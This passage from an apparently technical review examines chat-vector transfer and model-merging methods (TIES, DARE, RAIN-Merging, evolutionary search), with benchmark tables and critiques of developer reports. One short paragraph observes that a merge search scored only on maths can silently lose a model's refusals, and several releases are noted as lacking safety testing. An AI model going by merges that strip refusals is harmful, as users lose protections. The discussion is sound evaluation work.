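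The final model lost some of its ability to follow instructions. It scored 75.9 on the Thai IFEval, close to R1 Distill and more than 5 points below Typhoon. Adding 20,000 general instruction examples to the fine-tuning data raised this score to 77.8, but lowered the English IFEval score from 85.1 to 77.8.

The measurements have some problems. Pipatanakul and colleagues chose the merging weights and training data using the same benchmarks they report, so the final scores are somewhat optimistic. They say a reply counts as reasoned only if its reasoning isn't empty, but their printed pseudocode checks only that the reasoning's length is at least zero, which is always true. They count a reply as Thai if it contains only Thai and English characters and no more English than Thai. That rule presumably covers only the final answer, since the reasoning is meant to be in English. They don't report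 how long the replies were or how often they failed to end.

A second test partly addresses the first of these problems. Pipatanakul and colleagues applied the finished recipe to SEA-LION 70B, another group's assistant for South-East Asian languages. Its Thai MATH500 score rose from 58.9 to 83.5, and it replied in Thai about 90% of the time before and after. Its English IFEval score fell from 89.5 to 83.3. The recipe therefore works on a model that wasn't used to choose the settings, with a similar drop in instruction following.

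### Adding instruction following to a reasoning model

A developer can also add an assistant's delta to a reasoning model. *RAIN-Merging* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this because reasoning models often solve a problem but ignore the requested format. The paper compares the main directions of the reasoning delta and the instruction delta, both taken from the same base model, and finds cosine similarities below 0.1 throughout the network.

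The low similarity doesn't make simple addition safe. Instruction-tuned models never learn to separate working from answer, and a merged model may fail to produce the marker that closes the working. The working then counts as part of the reply and can break, for example, a limit on length. RAIN-Merging protects the markers by removing part of the instruction delta. A layer with weights W turns an input h into Wh, so adding D changes its output by Dh. The method runs a few reasoning examples through the model, collects the inputs at the positions of the markers as the columns of a matrix H, and replaces D with

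D′ = D(I − HH⁺)

where I is the identity matrix and H⁺ is the pseudoinverse of H. Now D′h is zero for every collected input. If the only such input were (1, 0), a row (0.2, 0.1) of the delta would become (0, 0.1). The method then strengthens the delta in the attention heads that focus most on the user's instructions.

The protection is approximate because the delta still changes other tokens, and attention carries those changes to the markers. The bound in *RAIN-Merging* on the remaining disturbance grows with the size of the delta, so it guarantees less when the delta is large. Huang, Liu and colleagues report better instruction following on four benchmarks, with reasoning and general ability maintained on nine others.

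Ordinary fine-tuning can also make a model stop reasoning. Feng, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation*, trained four reasoning models on Rust programming problems with solutions but no reasoning steps. They then merged each fine-tuned model with its original, using the largest coefficient for the fine-tuning delta at which the merged model still reasoned on every problem in a separate set. This is quick to check because a model that has stopped reasoning ends its reasoning section immediately. In the table, "Other tests" is an average over mathematics, instruction following and science.

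| Model | Rust: original | Rust: fine-tuned | Rust: merged | Replies with reasoning: fine-tuned | Replies with reasoning: merged | Other tests: original | Other tests: fine-tuned | Other tests: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker 7B | 56.9 | 57.3 | 60.7 | 0% | 99% | 45.4 | 32.9 | 46.0 |
| R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 30.6 | 50.1 | 41.6 | 64% | 100% | 51.0 | 48.6 | 50.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 46.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100% | 100% | 59.9 | 59.4 | 59.4 |
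| Apriel 15B | 62.8 | 63.6 | 66.5 | 33% | 100% | 56.9 | 56.5 | 59.4 |

Fine-tuning stopped OpenThinker from reasoning about Rust altogether. Its Rust score hardly changed, but its average on the other tests fell by more than 12 points, so a developer who tested only Rust would have missed the damage. Merging repaired the damage and gave the best Rust score. With R1 Distill Qwen, restoring the reasoning removed almost half of the gain in Rust.

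Feng and colleagues suggest that a loss of reasoning may be an early sign that a model is forgetting other skills. Apriel is a counterexample, since after fine-tuning it reasoned in only a third of its Rust replies but scored almost the same as before on the other tests. Adding a chat delta to a reasoning model could cause a loss of reasoning with or without a loss of other skills, because the delta also comes from training on replies that contain no reasoning. Checking the first few tokens of some replies would show whether the model still reasons, but measuring how well it reasons would require testing its answers.

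## Combining a chat vector with other weight changes

A developer may want to combine several changes in one model, such as a chat vector and a delta from medical training. The deltas come from separate training runs, so they may push the same weight in opposite directions. If the chat vector raises a weight by 0.6 and the medical delta lowers it by 0.3, adding them raises the weight by 0.3 and averaging them raises it by 0.15. In both cases, the weight ends up at a value that neither training run produced.

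By the first-order argument in section 2, chat behaviour survives if the domain delta's total effect on chat prompts is small, even if the chat vector and the domain delta conflict at many individual weights. The two best-known merging methods, TIES and DARE, nevertheless edit the deltas entry by entry.

### TIES on four weights

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, blame poor merges on two kinds of interference. One is the clash of signs. The other comes from small entries that hardly matter to their own model but dilute an important entry from another model when someone averages the two. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) describes these small entries as noise that builds up during fine-tuning. The method has three steps:

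1. Trim each delta by keeping its largest entries and setting the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign for each weight by adding up the trimmed entries and taking the sign of the total.
3. Average the entries that have the elected sign, ignoring zeros and entries with the other sign.

The result, multiplied by a scaling coefficient, goes back onto the shared base. Here is the calculation for four weights, keeping three entries from each delta:

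| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat delta | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Domain delta | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.02 |
| Chat delta, trimmed | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Domain delta, trimmed | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Elected sign | + | + | + | none |
| TIES | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Plain average | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.015 |
| Plain sum | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.03 |

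Unlike averaging, TIES keeps the first two weights at full size. But on weight 3, where the deltas agree, it gives only half of what addition gives. Doubling the scaling coefficient would correct weight 3 but would also double the first two weights. TIES also discards the domain delta's −0.3 on weight 1, even if the domain skill depended on it.

When a merge combines only two deltas, it always resolves a conflict between entries by keeping the larger one. *SimMerge* (2026) states the two-model rule this way, but it keeps entries above a minimum size rather than a fixed share of them.

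Yadav and colleagues tested TIES on small language and image models, each fine-tuned on a single task. With settings tuned on held-out data, TIES beat plain addition by 0.7 points on T5-base, 3.6 on T5-large, and 3.5 and 1.5 on the two image models. With fixed settings (the top 20% of entries and a coefficient of 1), it still beat plain addition on three of the four models but scored 3.5 points lower on T5-base. Even the tuned merges scored 8 to 17 points below the separate fine-tuned models. The tests also favour TIES in one respect, because sign conflicts become more common as more models are merged, and a chat vector usually has only one or two other deltas to combine with.

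### DARE, and why large deltas break it

DARE stands for "drop and rescale". Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, set each entry of a delta to zero with probability p and multiply the remaining entries by 1/(1 − p). The expected value of an entry d is then

p × 0 + (1 − p) × d/(1 − p) = d

Suppose each entry of the chat vector is set to zero with probability p = 0.9 and the remaining entries are multiplied by 10. An entry of 0.001 then becomes 0.01 one time in ten and zero otherwise, so its expected value is still 0.001. A layer multiplies its weights by its inputs and adds up the products, so its expected output doesn't change either.

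Yu and colleagues could usually drop 90% of the entries with little loss in performance, and WizardMath 70B, a model fine-tuned for mathematics, still performed well with 99% dropped. The rescaling is essential. When they dropped 90% of the entries of the 7B version without rescaling, the cosine similarity between its internal signals and the original ones fell to about 0.68, compared with more than 0.95 with rescaling.

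Yu and colleagues hypothesise that sparser deltas interfere less when merged. At p = 0.9, both deltas keep their entry for a given weight only 1% of the time, so they rarely conflict directly. But the merged delta still equals the plain sum on average. In the example above with p = 0.5, the first weight changes by 0, 1.2, −0.6 or 0.6 with equal probability, which averages to 0.3, the same change as plain addition. DARE therefore replaces a consistent partial cancellation with random errors around the same value, so any benefit must come from something other than the average.

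The proof holds for entries of any size, so it can't explain why DARE fails on large deltas, but the variance of the results can. After DARE, an entry of size d has a variance of d²p/(1 − p), so its typical error grows in proportion to d. The combined error of tiny entries is small compared with what the base weights contribute to a layer's output, but the combined error of large entries can overwhelm that contribution.

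Yu and colleagues showed that DARE can fail on WizardCoder-Python 13B, a coding model built on Code Llama. Meta had made Code Llama by training Llama 2 on a further 500 billion tokens, mostly code. Yu and colleagues subtracted Llama 2's weights from WizardCoder's instead of Code Llama's, so the delta included this extra pretraining. Its entries were often above 0.01, while most entries of the delta from Code Llama were below 0.0002. Dropping only 10% of the entries in the delta from Llama 2 cut the HumanEval score from 63.4 to 0. They conclude that DARE works when entries stay within about 0.002, and note that continual pretraining can push them to around 0.03.

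### Do TIES and DARE beat plain addition?

Yu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They merged three fine-tunes of Llama 2 13B: WizardLM for general instructions, WizardMath for mathematics, and a third model fine-tuned on coding instructions. In the table, "best source" is the highest score any of the merged models had alone. AlpacaEval measures how often a model's replies to general instructions beat a reference model's.

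| Merged deltas | Test | Best source | Addition | Addition with DARE | TIES | TIES with DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General + maths | AlpacaEval | 67.2 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 68.6 | 68.7 |
| | GSM8K | 64.2 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 15.8 | 36.2 |
| General + code | AlpacaEval | 67.2 | 68.1 | 67.8 | 63.6 | 67.2 |
| | HumanEval | 36.6 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 0.0 | 18.3 |
| All three | AlpacaEval | 67.2 | 69.0 | 69.3 | 65.9 | 72.5 |
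| | GSM8K | 64.2 | 58.5 | 56.5 | 62.6 | 58.0 |
| | HumanEval | 36.6 | 18.3 | 23.2 | 22.0 | 29.3 |

Addition beat TIES in nine of the study's 17 comparisons and lost in the other eight, but the results were more uneven than that count suggests. When TIES lost, the merged model sometimes lost nearly all of the tested ability, as on GSM8K with the general and mathematics deltas. A HumanEval score of zero suggests that the merged model had stopped producing usable code, since its general source model scored 36.6.

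Adding DARE to plain addition raised the score in 11 of the 17 comparisons. Most scores changed by less than 2 points, and the two larger gains were both on HumanEval, where 5 points is about eight problems. DARE's random choices would also differ on another run. Yu and colleagues credit the combination of DARE and addition for a merged model that beats WizardMath by 3.18% on GSM8K, but plain addition scored slightly higher on the same merge (66.34 against 66.26).

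DARE helped TIES much more, in 14 of the 17 comparisons. Yu and colleagues explain that DARE has already set most entries to zero, so TIES's trimming step removes zeros instead of small entries that the model needs. If that's right, the improvement comes largely from disabling part of TIES.

This evidence therefore gives users of plain addition little reason to switch methods, but it is dated. It comes from 13B models from 2023, whose fine-tuning was far lighter than the full post-training behind a chat vector. Merging all three deltas by addition also lost half of the general model's HumanEval score, so there is a real problem even if neither method solves it reliably. *SimMerge* instead learns to choose a merging rule based on how similar the models are, which makes sense if no single rule is best for every pair.

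### How exact the entries have to be

TIES assumes that the sign of an entry matters. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, tested this on Llama 3 8B Instruct and other models by altering each model's delta and adding it back to that model's base. They multiplied a random share p of the entries by a number k and the others by (1 − kp)/(1 − p), which again leaves the expected delta unchanged. Setting k = 0 gives DARE, and a negative k reverses the signs of the selected entries. With p = 0.1 and k = −1, a tenth of the entries change sign and the rest are scaled up by 22%.

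Performance stayed close to the original when the alterations were moderate, including in some settings with reversed signs. Tang and colleagues conclude that the delta's collective behaviour matters more than the direction of any single entry. This weakens the case for electing signs one weight at a time, but signs still matter. The other entries keep their signs, and the rescaling makes up for the reversed ones on average.

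A second experiment shows which changes ruin a delta. Tang and colleagues chose entries by sign rather than at random, multiplying all the negative ones by k and rescaling the positive ones. They then repeated this using the sign of each entry's product with the gradient of the loss. That sign estimates whether enlarging the entry would raise or lower the loss. The table gives GSM8K scores.

| k | Entries chosen at random | Negative entries | Entries with a negative product |
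|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76.4 | 74.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 76.2 | 76.0 | 26.8 |
| 1.1 | 75.9 | 75.6 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 75.6 | 74.8 | 0 |

Errors unrelated to an entry's effect on the loss largely cancel, even when they depend on the entry's sign, but errors that correlate with that effect accumulate over billions of weights and ruin the model. The change in the k = 1.1 row enlarges the entries that lower the loss and shrinks those that raise it, so to first order the model should improve. The score instead fell to almost zero, presumably because so many coordinated changes move the model far outside the region where the gradient accurately predicts changes in the loss.

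This helps explain why TIES has had mixed results. TIES selects entries by size, not at random, and Tang and colleagues calculate that this trimming tends to raise the loss, whereas DARE leaves it about the same. They also found that trimming made models perform worse, although Yadav and colleagues had kept only the top 20% of entries in smaller models with little drop in performance. Similarly, when Yu and colleagues removed the smallest 70% of a 7B model's delta entries, the model scored 46.7 on GSM8K, but rescaling the remaining entries, as DARE does, cut the score to 0.4. A user who trims a delta and then raises its coefficient to compensate runs the same risk.

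All of these tests add the delta back to the base it came from. A delta transferred to a different base already has cross-term error from the difference between the two bases, so it may tolerate less editing.

### Merging siblings and adding to a new base

Yadav et al. and Yu et al. designed their methods for siblings, which are models fine-tuned separately from the same base B, and their methods add the siblings' deltas back to B. A chat vector is added to a different base, T. But if T was made from B by continual pretraining, the result is B plus two deltas, one from continual pretraining and one from chat training. A merging program will therefore accept T and B's official assistant as two siblings.

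TIES can work badly for combining a chat vector, D, with the change from continual pretraining, E, because E may be much larger. Suppose typical entries are 0.03 in E and 0.002 in D, the sizes that Yu and colleagues give for continual pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Where the signs differ, TIES keeps the entry from E and discards the one from D. Where they agree, it averages the two to 0.016, about half of E's entry. If the two deltas are unrelated, each case covers about half of the weights that survive trimming. The merged model would lose much of its post-training, and its language training would be scaled unevenly across weights. DARE would also do damage, because it would drop entries from E, which is too large for that method.

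It is safer to leave the adapted base unchanged and edit only the chat vector, if anything. With a single delta, however, TIES has no signs to elect. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) notes this about its own merge of a language model's weights into a model that also takes images, where only the trimming and addition steps remained. DARE likewise has no conflict to reduce here, so it can save storage but has no obvious way to improve the transfer.

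The choice of base in the program's settings also matters. If a program measures every change from the base it is given, and that base is set to T, it computes P − T instead of P − B. Adding P − T to T at full strength returns the official assistant P, without the new language.

### Half a chat delta and half a medical delta

Cao and colleagues started from the Llama 3.1 8B base and added half of Llama 3.1's own post-training delta and half of the medical delta from Llama 3. They recommend this combination for developers who have a specialised model built on an old release when the new release already has an official assistant.

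With both coefficients at one half, the sum is an ordinary average of two complete models:

T + ½D₁ + ½D₂ = ½(T + D₁) + ½(T + D₂)

The first is Llama 3.1 Instruct, and the second is the transferred medical model described earlier. The table compares the average with both. (It leaves out MGSM, because the paper's MGSM scores for the medical models repeat their GSM8K scores exactly, which is probably a copying error.)

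| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Llama 3.1 base + medical delta | Half of each delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.5 | 75.4 | 82.3 |
| MMLU | 69.4 | 67.7 | 70.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.6 | 43.4 | 48.3 |
| GPQA | 29.7 | 29.5 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K | 84.2 | 74.5 | 84.1 |
| MATH | 49.7 | 24.4 | 40.8 |
| HumanEval | 69.5 | 56.7 | 64.6 |
| ARC Challenge | 83.7 | 78.5 | 83.2 |

On general tests, the mixture scores much higher than the medical model and close to Llama 3.1 Instruct on most. It clearly beats both on IFEval and GPQA. Averages of related models have outperformed the individual models before, and Cao and colleagues cite earlier work on such "model soups". They attribute the gains over the medical model to the knowledge in Llama 3.1's post-training, but this can't explain why the mixture outscores Llama 3.1 Instruct, which has all of that post-training.

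The average over the six medical subjects, however, fell from 89.8 to 84.1, so the mixture kept about half of the medical model's 12-point lead over Llama 3 Instruct. Anatomy fell from 84.4 to 75.6, barely above Llama 3 Instruct's 74.8, while college biology fell only from 94.4 to 93.8.

A conflict between the deltas may not have caused the fall. Half of the medical delta might have produced the same fall on its own, but Cao and colleagues didn't test that. They also tried only this one pair of coefficients, although they say that users can adjust them. Adding both deltas in full would not obviously help, because the medical delta is measured from a base model and so includes some assistant training, which would then be applied twice.

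### Searching for the coefficients

Each delta can have its own coefficient and its own share of entries to keep, so trying every combination by hand soon becomes impractical. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) at Sakana AI automated the search for these settings. To build a model that solves mathematics problems in Japanese, they merged three descendants of Mistral 7B: the Japanese assistant Shisa Gamma and two English mathematics models, WizardMath and Abel.

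The main search tunes six numbers for a merge that combines DARE and TIES: a coefficient and a share of entries to keep for each of the three models. An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES samples a small group of settings, builds and scores the merged models, and shifts its sampling towards the settings that scored best. The search ran for 1,000 trials, each scoring a merged model on 1,069 GSM8K problems translated into Japanese. An answer counted only if its last number was right and its reasoning was in Japanese. The method involves no gradient training, but the merged models must generate about a million answers.

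The table shows scores on the final test, which used 250 other problems (the Japanese part of MGSM), and average scores on a suite of Japanese language tests.

| 7B model | Japanese maths | Japanese language suite |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| TIES, settings from a tutorial | 4.4 | 63.7 |
| DARE with TIES, settings from a tutorial | 35.2 | 66.3 |
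| DARE with TIES, evolved settings | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Best fine-tune on the 1,069 problems | 43.2 | 55.9 |

The search improved the same merging method by 17 points, and the merged model also beat models fine-tuned on the problems used for the search. In most cases, fine-tuning also damaged the models' general Japanese. WizardMath scores 83.2 on GSM8K in English, so its 18.4 in Japanese partly reflects the language it replies in and how well it understands the questions. The merge seems to have added existing mathematical ability to a model that could use Japanese, much as the Thai merge did with DeepSeek's reasoning.

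The three evolved coefficients were similar and added up to nearly 2, so the search settled on something closer to a sum than to an average. It kept the largest share of entries from the Japanese model, whose base had continual pretraining on 100 billion tokens. Akiba and colleagues suggest that such a large change is harder to thin out, which is consistent with the failure of DARE on the coding model. Their comparison doesn't include plain addition, so it is unclear whether a search over three simple coefficients would have done as well.

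A second kind of search keeps the weights fixed and looks for a path through the layers of two models, such as running most of one model and then alternating between the two. Applied to the evolved merge and Shisa Gamma, it raised the mathematics score to 55.2. But the combined model has 10 billion parameters, and its score on the language suite fell to 66.2. With 250 problems, a difference of 3 points could also easily be chance. Akiba and colleagues tried every order of the source models and reported the best scores, which biases this result slightly upward.

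In a search like this, the best of 1,000 candidates will score better on the problems used to select it than on new ones, so the separate 250 problems are necessary. A good score on them can't be explained by lucky selection or by memorising the search problems, but they come from the same benchmark and are in the same style. The language suite is a broader check, but it includes its own version of MGSM, which accounts for about half of the merged model's 4.4-point gain over Shisa Gamma.

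Akiba and colleagues first took their search problems from a translation of GSM8K's training set, but the mathematics models had already trained on the originals, so the scores were unreliable. Public leaderboards offer less protection against misleading scores. Akiba and colleagues describe Automerger, an experiment that repeatedly merges two random models from the top 20 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and predict that its merges will overfit the leaderboard's tests. In January 2024, a DARE merge by Yu and colleagues reached first place among 7B models on the same leaderboard. It averaged 75.49, against 75.29 for WestSeverus, one of its source models, and that lead is too small to show much about which model a user would prefer.

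If a fitness test doesn't measure a behavior, the search can lose that behavior without anyone noticing. For example, if the test counts only correct answers to mathematics problems, a candidate that no longer refuses harmful requests can score as well as one that still refuses them. A search that includes a chat vector would therefore need to score instruction following and refusals along with the new skill, and keep separate prompts for the final test of each.

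## What model developers report from practice

Teams that release models describe their methods in technical reports and in model cards, the pages that accompany a model's weights. These case reports record what a team chose, but rarely what else it tried or how the model would have scored without the chat vector.

These reports also make successes more visible than failures, because a team whose merge makes a model worse will usually drop the merge and release something else. Cheng and colleagues are an exception, since they published both the Cantonese 30B merge, which scored below its donor, and the 8B merge, which scored above its donor.

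### Four Japanese models from rinna

The Japanese company rinna gives unusually complete recipes. It made *Llama 3 Youko 8B* by training Llama 3 8B on 22 billion tokens of Japanese and English, and *Gemma 2 Baku 2B* by training Gemma 2 2B on 80 billion. It used 18 billion for *Qwen2.5 Bakeneko 32B*, according to the hosting company Featherless (2025). It then made assistants from these base models and from a 70B version of Youko. The company dates the two Youko assistants to July 2024, the Baku assistant to October 2024 and the Bakeneko assistant to February 2025.

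| Assistant | Training before the chat vector | Coefficient | Training after the chat vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Youko 8B Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.5 | DPO |
| Llama 3 Youko 70B Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.5 | None listed |
| Gemma 2 Baku 2B Instruct | None listed | 1 | ORPO |
| Qwen2.5 Bakeneko 32B Instruct | None listed | 1 | SimPO |

(ORPO and SimPO are preference-training methods like DPO, but they need no second copy of the model as a reference.)

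In all four cases, rinna used the chat vector as one step among several. It added half the vector to the models it had already fine-tuned and the whole vector to the others. This fits the Chinese-LLaMA results, where half the vector was enough for a fine-tuned model but not for a plain one. But the two Youko models are also the earlier ones and the only ones built on Llama, so rinna may have had other reasons for the difference. For its reasoning model *QwQ Bakeneko 32B* (2025), rinna used a coefficient of 0.8.

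Someone else added 0.8 times the Llama 3 delta to the Youko 8B base and released the result as *Llama 3 youko 8b instruct chatvector*. The short model card mentions no further training and gives no scores. This model and the Basque model of Sarasua and colleagues are among the few examples here of transferred models released without further training.

All four rinna recipes leave out the embedding layer. Rinna doesn't explain why, but mismatched vocabularies can't be the reason, because each model uses the official assistant's tokenizer. Leaving out the layer loses post-training's changes to the chat markers. That may do little harm when the model is also trained in the chat format, as all four were, but someone who copies the recipe without that training may have more trouble.

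The text of the card for rinna's *Qwen2.5 Bakeneko 32B Instruct* describes subtracting the Instruct model from the base, which would give the delta the wrong sign. The formula below it has the right order, as does the text of Chen, Wakatsuki and Sawada's *Gemma 2 Baku 2B Instruct*, which describes a smaller model.

According to their model cards, *Llama 3 Youko 8B Instruct* and *Llama 3 Youko 70B Instruct* repeat text more often than their base counterparts. rinna recommends a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the probability of tokens the model has already used, and used the same penalty in its own benchmarks. Preference training can't be the only cause, since the 70B model's card doesn't list any preference training. The cause could be the fine-tuning, the chat vector or the way they combine.

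None of the four model cards gives scores from before and after adding the vector, and comparisons with rival models are very weak evidence of its effect. On nine tests listed in NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B Instruct*, the Swallow model, another Japanese assistant, averages 0.572 and Youko 8B Instruct averages 0.521. Three quarters of the difference comes from two of the tests. The two teams also started from different Llama releases and used their own training data.

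### An Estonian model with the vector last

*EstLLM* (2026) describes adding the official chat vector after the developers' own instruction tuning and preference training. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 47.9 billion tokens, then fine-tuned it on instructions and ran DPO on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset. They had no Estonian preference data, so they relied on the DPO training to carry over from other languages.

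When the chat vector is added last, no later training can weaken what it added, but none can repair a conflict between the vector and the team's own post-training either. rinna's 8B recipe puts DPO after the vector, so the preference data acts on the combined model, but neither team's recipe shows which order is better. Testing this would only require the same three ingredients in both orders.

### SEA-LION's scores at each stage

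AI Singapore, a national research programme, builds the SEA-LION models for South-East Asian languages. In *SEA-LION*, Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give the best before-and-after scores of any developer here. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B on 200 billion tokens, of which 55% were in South-East Asian languages, 25% English and 20% code.

With Llama, they therefore trained a finished assistant directly on raw text. Their figures imply that this cut its English IFEval score from 77 to about 59, even though a quarter of the text was English. They then fine-tuned both models on 16.8 million instruction pairs, first mostly in English and then mostly in South-East Asian languages. Larger Gemma and Qwen assistants generated 5 million of the pairs.

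After fine-tuning, the team merged models several times, with one round of SimPO before the last merge. For Gemma, the first merge combined the fine-tuned model with Google's official assistant. For Llama, the first merge combined only the team's own checkpoints, and the second added Meta's assistant and two others from the Llama 3 family.

The scores in the table are averages over Indonesian, Vietnamese and Thai, plus Tamil for the language tasks, which test skills such as understanding, translation and reasoning. "Conversation" is a local version of MT-Bench.

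| Model | Language tasks | Instruction following | Conversation | English IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2 9B** | | | | |
| Official assistant | 58.4 | 79.2 | 70.2 | 74.4 |
| SEA-LION, fine-tuned | 60.2 | 82.8 | 59.4 | 83.0 |
| Merged with official assistant | 62.8 | 87.7 | 65.3 | 82.1 |
| After SimPO | 62.0 | 84.4 | 72.0 | 80.2 |
| After final merge | 62.3 | 87.0 | 69.4 | 81.9 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | | |
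| Official assistant | 40.9 | 71.8 | 56.1 | 77.0 |
| SEA-LION, fine-tuned | 51.2 | 73.4 | 50.5 | 78.8 |
| Own checkpoints merged | 53.0 | 77.3 | 53.8 | 76.2 |
| Merged with official and two other assistants | 49.8 | 82.2 | 58.2 | 82.6 |
| After SimPO | 44.9 | 77.0 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| After final merge | 55.4 | 82.2 | 65.4 | 80.4 |

After fine-tuning on millions of examples, Gemma scored 11 points lower on conversation than its official assistant, and Llama scored 6 points lower. Merging the official assistant back in recovered about half of the loss for Gemma and all of it for Llama, and raised instruction following in the local languages by about 5 points for both. So the official post-training still helped, even for a team with far more instruction data than most.

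The merge also brought in weaknesses from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which scores only 15.4 on the Tamil language tasks. Merging it in lowered SEA-LION's Tamil score from 46.6 to 35.4. Ng and colleagues describe the loss in the overall average as slight and accept it for the sake of better conversation in Vietnamese and Thai. The trade may have been a poor one for Tamil speakers, although the final merge brought the Tamil score back up to 43.6.

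It isn't clear how close these merges are to adding a chat vector. The team used MergeKit, a common merging program, and named methods such as DARE with TIES for particular steps. But they set the density, the share of each delta's entries to keep, to 1 throughout, so DARE dropped nothing and TIES trimmed nothing. If the program then added the changes in full, the first Gemma merge would be exactly the fine-tuned model plus the official chat vector, the combination that did best in the Chinese tests. If it averaged them, each change would be at half strength. Averaging seems more likely for the last Gemma merge, because it combined four models that mostly share the same language training, and adding that training several times over would probably have broken the model.

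The last Llama merge used Meta's assistant only as the reference point for measuring the changes in two SEA-LION checkpoints, so that step did not add Meta's post-training a second time.

The paper's overall averages, 55.3 for Google's assistant and 69.4 for the final Gemma SEA-LION model, can't have the same basis, so the 14-point lead may be misleading. The 55.3 is lower than nine of the ten scores printed beside it, while the 69.4 is higher than all four of the SEA-LION model's language-task scores. On the language tasks alone, the SEA-LION model leads by 4 points, and in conversation it is slightly behind Google's.

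### When a team's own fine-tuning falls short

In *MERaLiON-TextLLM*, another Singapore group (Huang, Vangani and colleagues, 2025) trained a Llama 3.1 8B base on 125 billion tokens of English, Chinese and Indonesian. They also fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 base on about 3 million instruction pairs, but the result was mostly worse than Meta's assistant, so they merged Meta's assistant with their own weights. They did not report the merging coefficients.

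| Model | General knowledge: English | Chinese | Indonesian | Malay | Logic: English | Chinese | Indonesian | Malay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 82.0 | 63.3 | 66.0 | 64.7 | 58.5 | 58.5 | 45.5 | 52.3 |
| Own instruction tuning | 73 | 60 | 58 | – | 56.3 | 52.3 | 46.6 | – |
| Merged model | 84.7 | 69.3 | 71.3 | 61.3 | 59.1 | 52.8 | 49.4 | 48.9 |

Huang, Vangani and colleagues say that the merged model consistently outperformed the other two in English, Chinese and Indonesian. It did so on general knowledge, but on Chinese logic questions it scored almost 6 points below Meta's assistant. It was also behind on both tests in Malay, which the added text didn't include. Some of its leads are small. The general knowledge scores are consistent with a test of 150 questions, which would make the English lead over Meta's assistant four questions.

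The merged model also scored higher than Meta's on a longer Indonesian exam, 57.6% to 54.8%, which supports the gain in that language. But all these exams test knowledge or logic, so they don't support the claim of better instruction following. The comparison with the team's own tuning is also uneven. According to the paper, that run started from the Llama 3.1 base rather than the base trained on an extra 125 billion tokens, so the merged model may have won partly because of the extra training.

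### Generating new training data instead

Whether a team needs a chat vector depends largely on whether it can get good instruction data. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that conversations in smaller languages are costly to collect and that machine-translated ones don't always work. Cheng and colleagues considered generating Cantonese data with a stronger model, but concluded that no open-weight model was fluent enough, so they used the chat vector first.

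AI Singapore has had better teacher models for its languages and has moved towards distilling from them. For *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT*, from October 2025, it used continual pretraining on about 100 billion tokens, followed by instruction tuning and merging. For *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, from May 2026, it started from Qwen3.6 27B and trained it to match the next-token scores of a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. It says post-training consisted only of this distillation and model merging. It doesn't say which models it merged, so readers can't tell whether an official assistant's delta was among them.

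The instruction-following score used to test version 4.5 counts a reply in the wrong language as a failure, so the English replies to Chinese questions in the early chat-vector work would have failed. AI Singapore warns that the model has had no safety alignment or testing against adversarial prompts, and leaves both to its users. rinna's four cards report no tests of refusal either, so these releases add no evidence on whether refusals survive the transfer.

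### Missing bases and licence terms

A developer can block chat vectors by not releasing a base model. Yamaguchi and colleagues list Microsoft's Phi-3 and Phi-4, LG's EXAONE 3.5, Almawave's Velvet and the Trillion models as families available only as chat models. Microsoft withheld the Phi base models for safety reasons.

Developers often don't disclose training data, even when they release both the base and post-trained models. Yamaguchi and colleagues could not find out how much text in each language they studied was used to train Qwen and Llama. Without this information, a developer can't tell in advance how much new text a base model needs, or whether the official post-training included any examples in the target language.

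Licences add a practical constraint, because the base and the delta both come from someone else's release. The terms of rinna's assistants depend on their source: Apache 2.0 for the Qwen model, Google's Gemma terms for Baku, and Meta's Llama 3 licence for Youko 70B. Merging several assistants can bring in several sets of terms, and Ng and colleagues say they considered how open the licences were when choosing models to merge.

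The licence terms for a merged model can still be confusing. The SEA-LION paper says both of its models have a fully open MIT licence, but the card for AI Singapore's *Gemma-SEA-LION-v3-9B-IT* lists the Gemma Community License. In its code repository, AI Singapore warns that models built on Llama 3 or Gemma may be bound by the source model's terms, including limits on commercial use, and tells users to go by each model's card.
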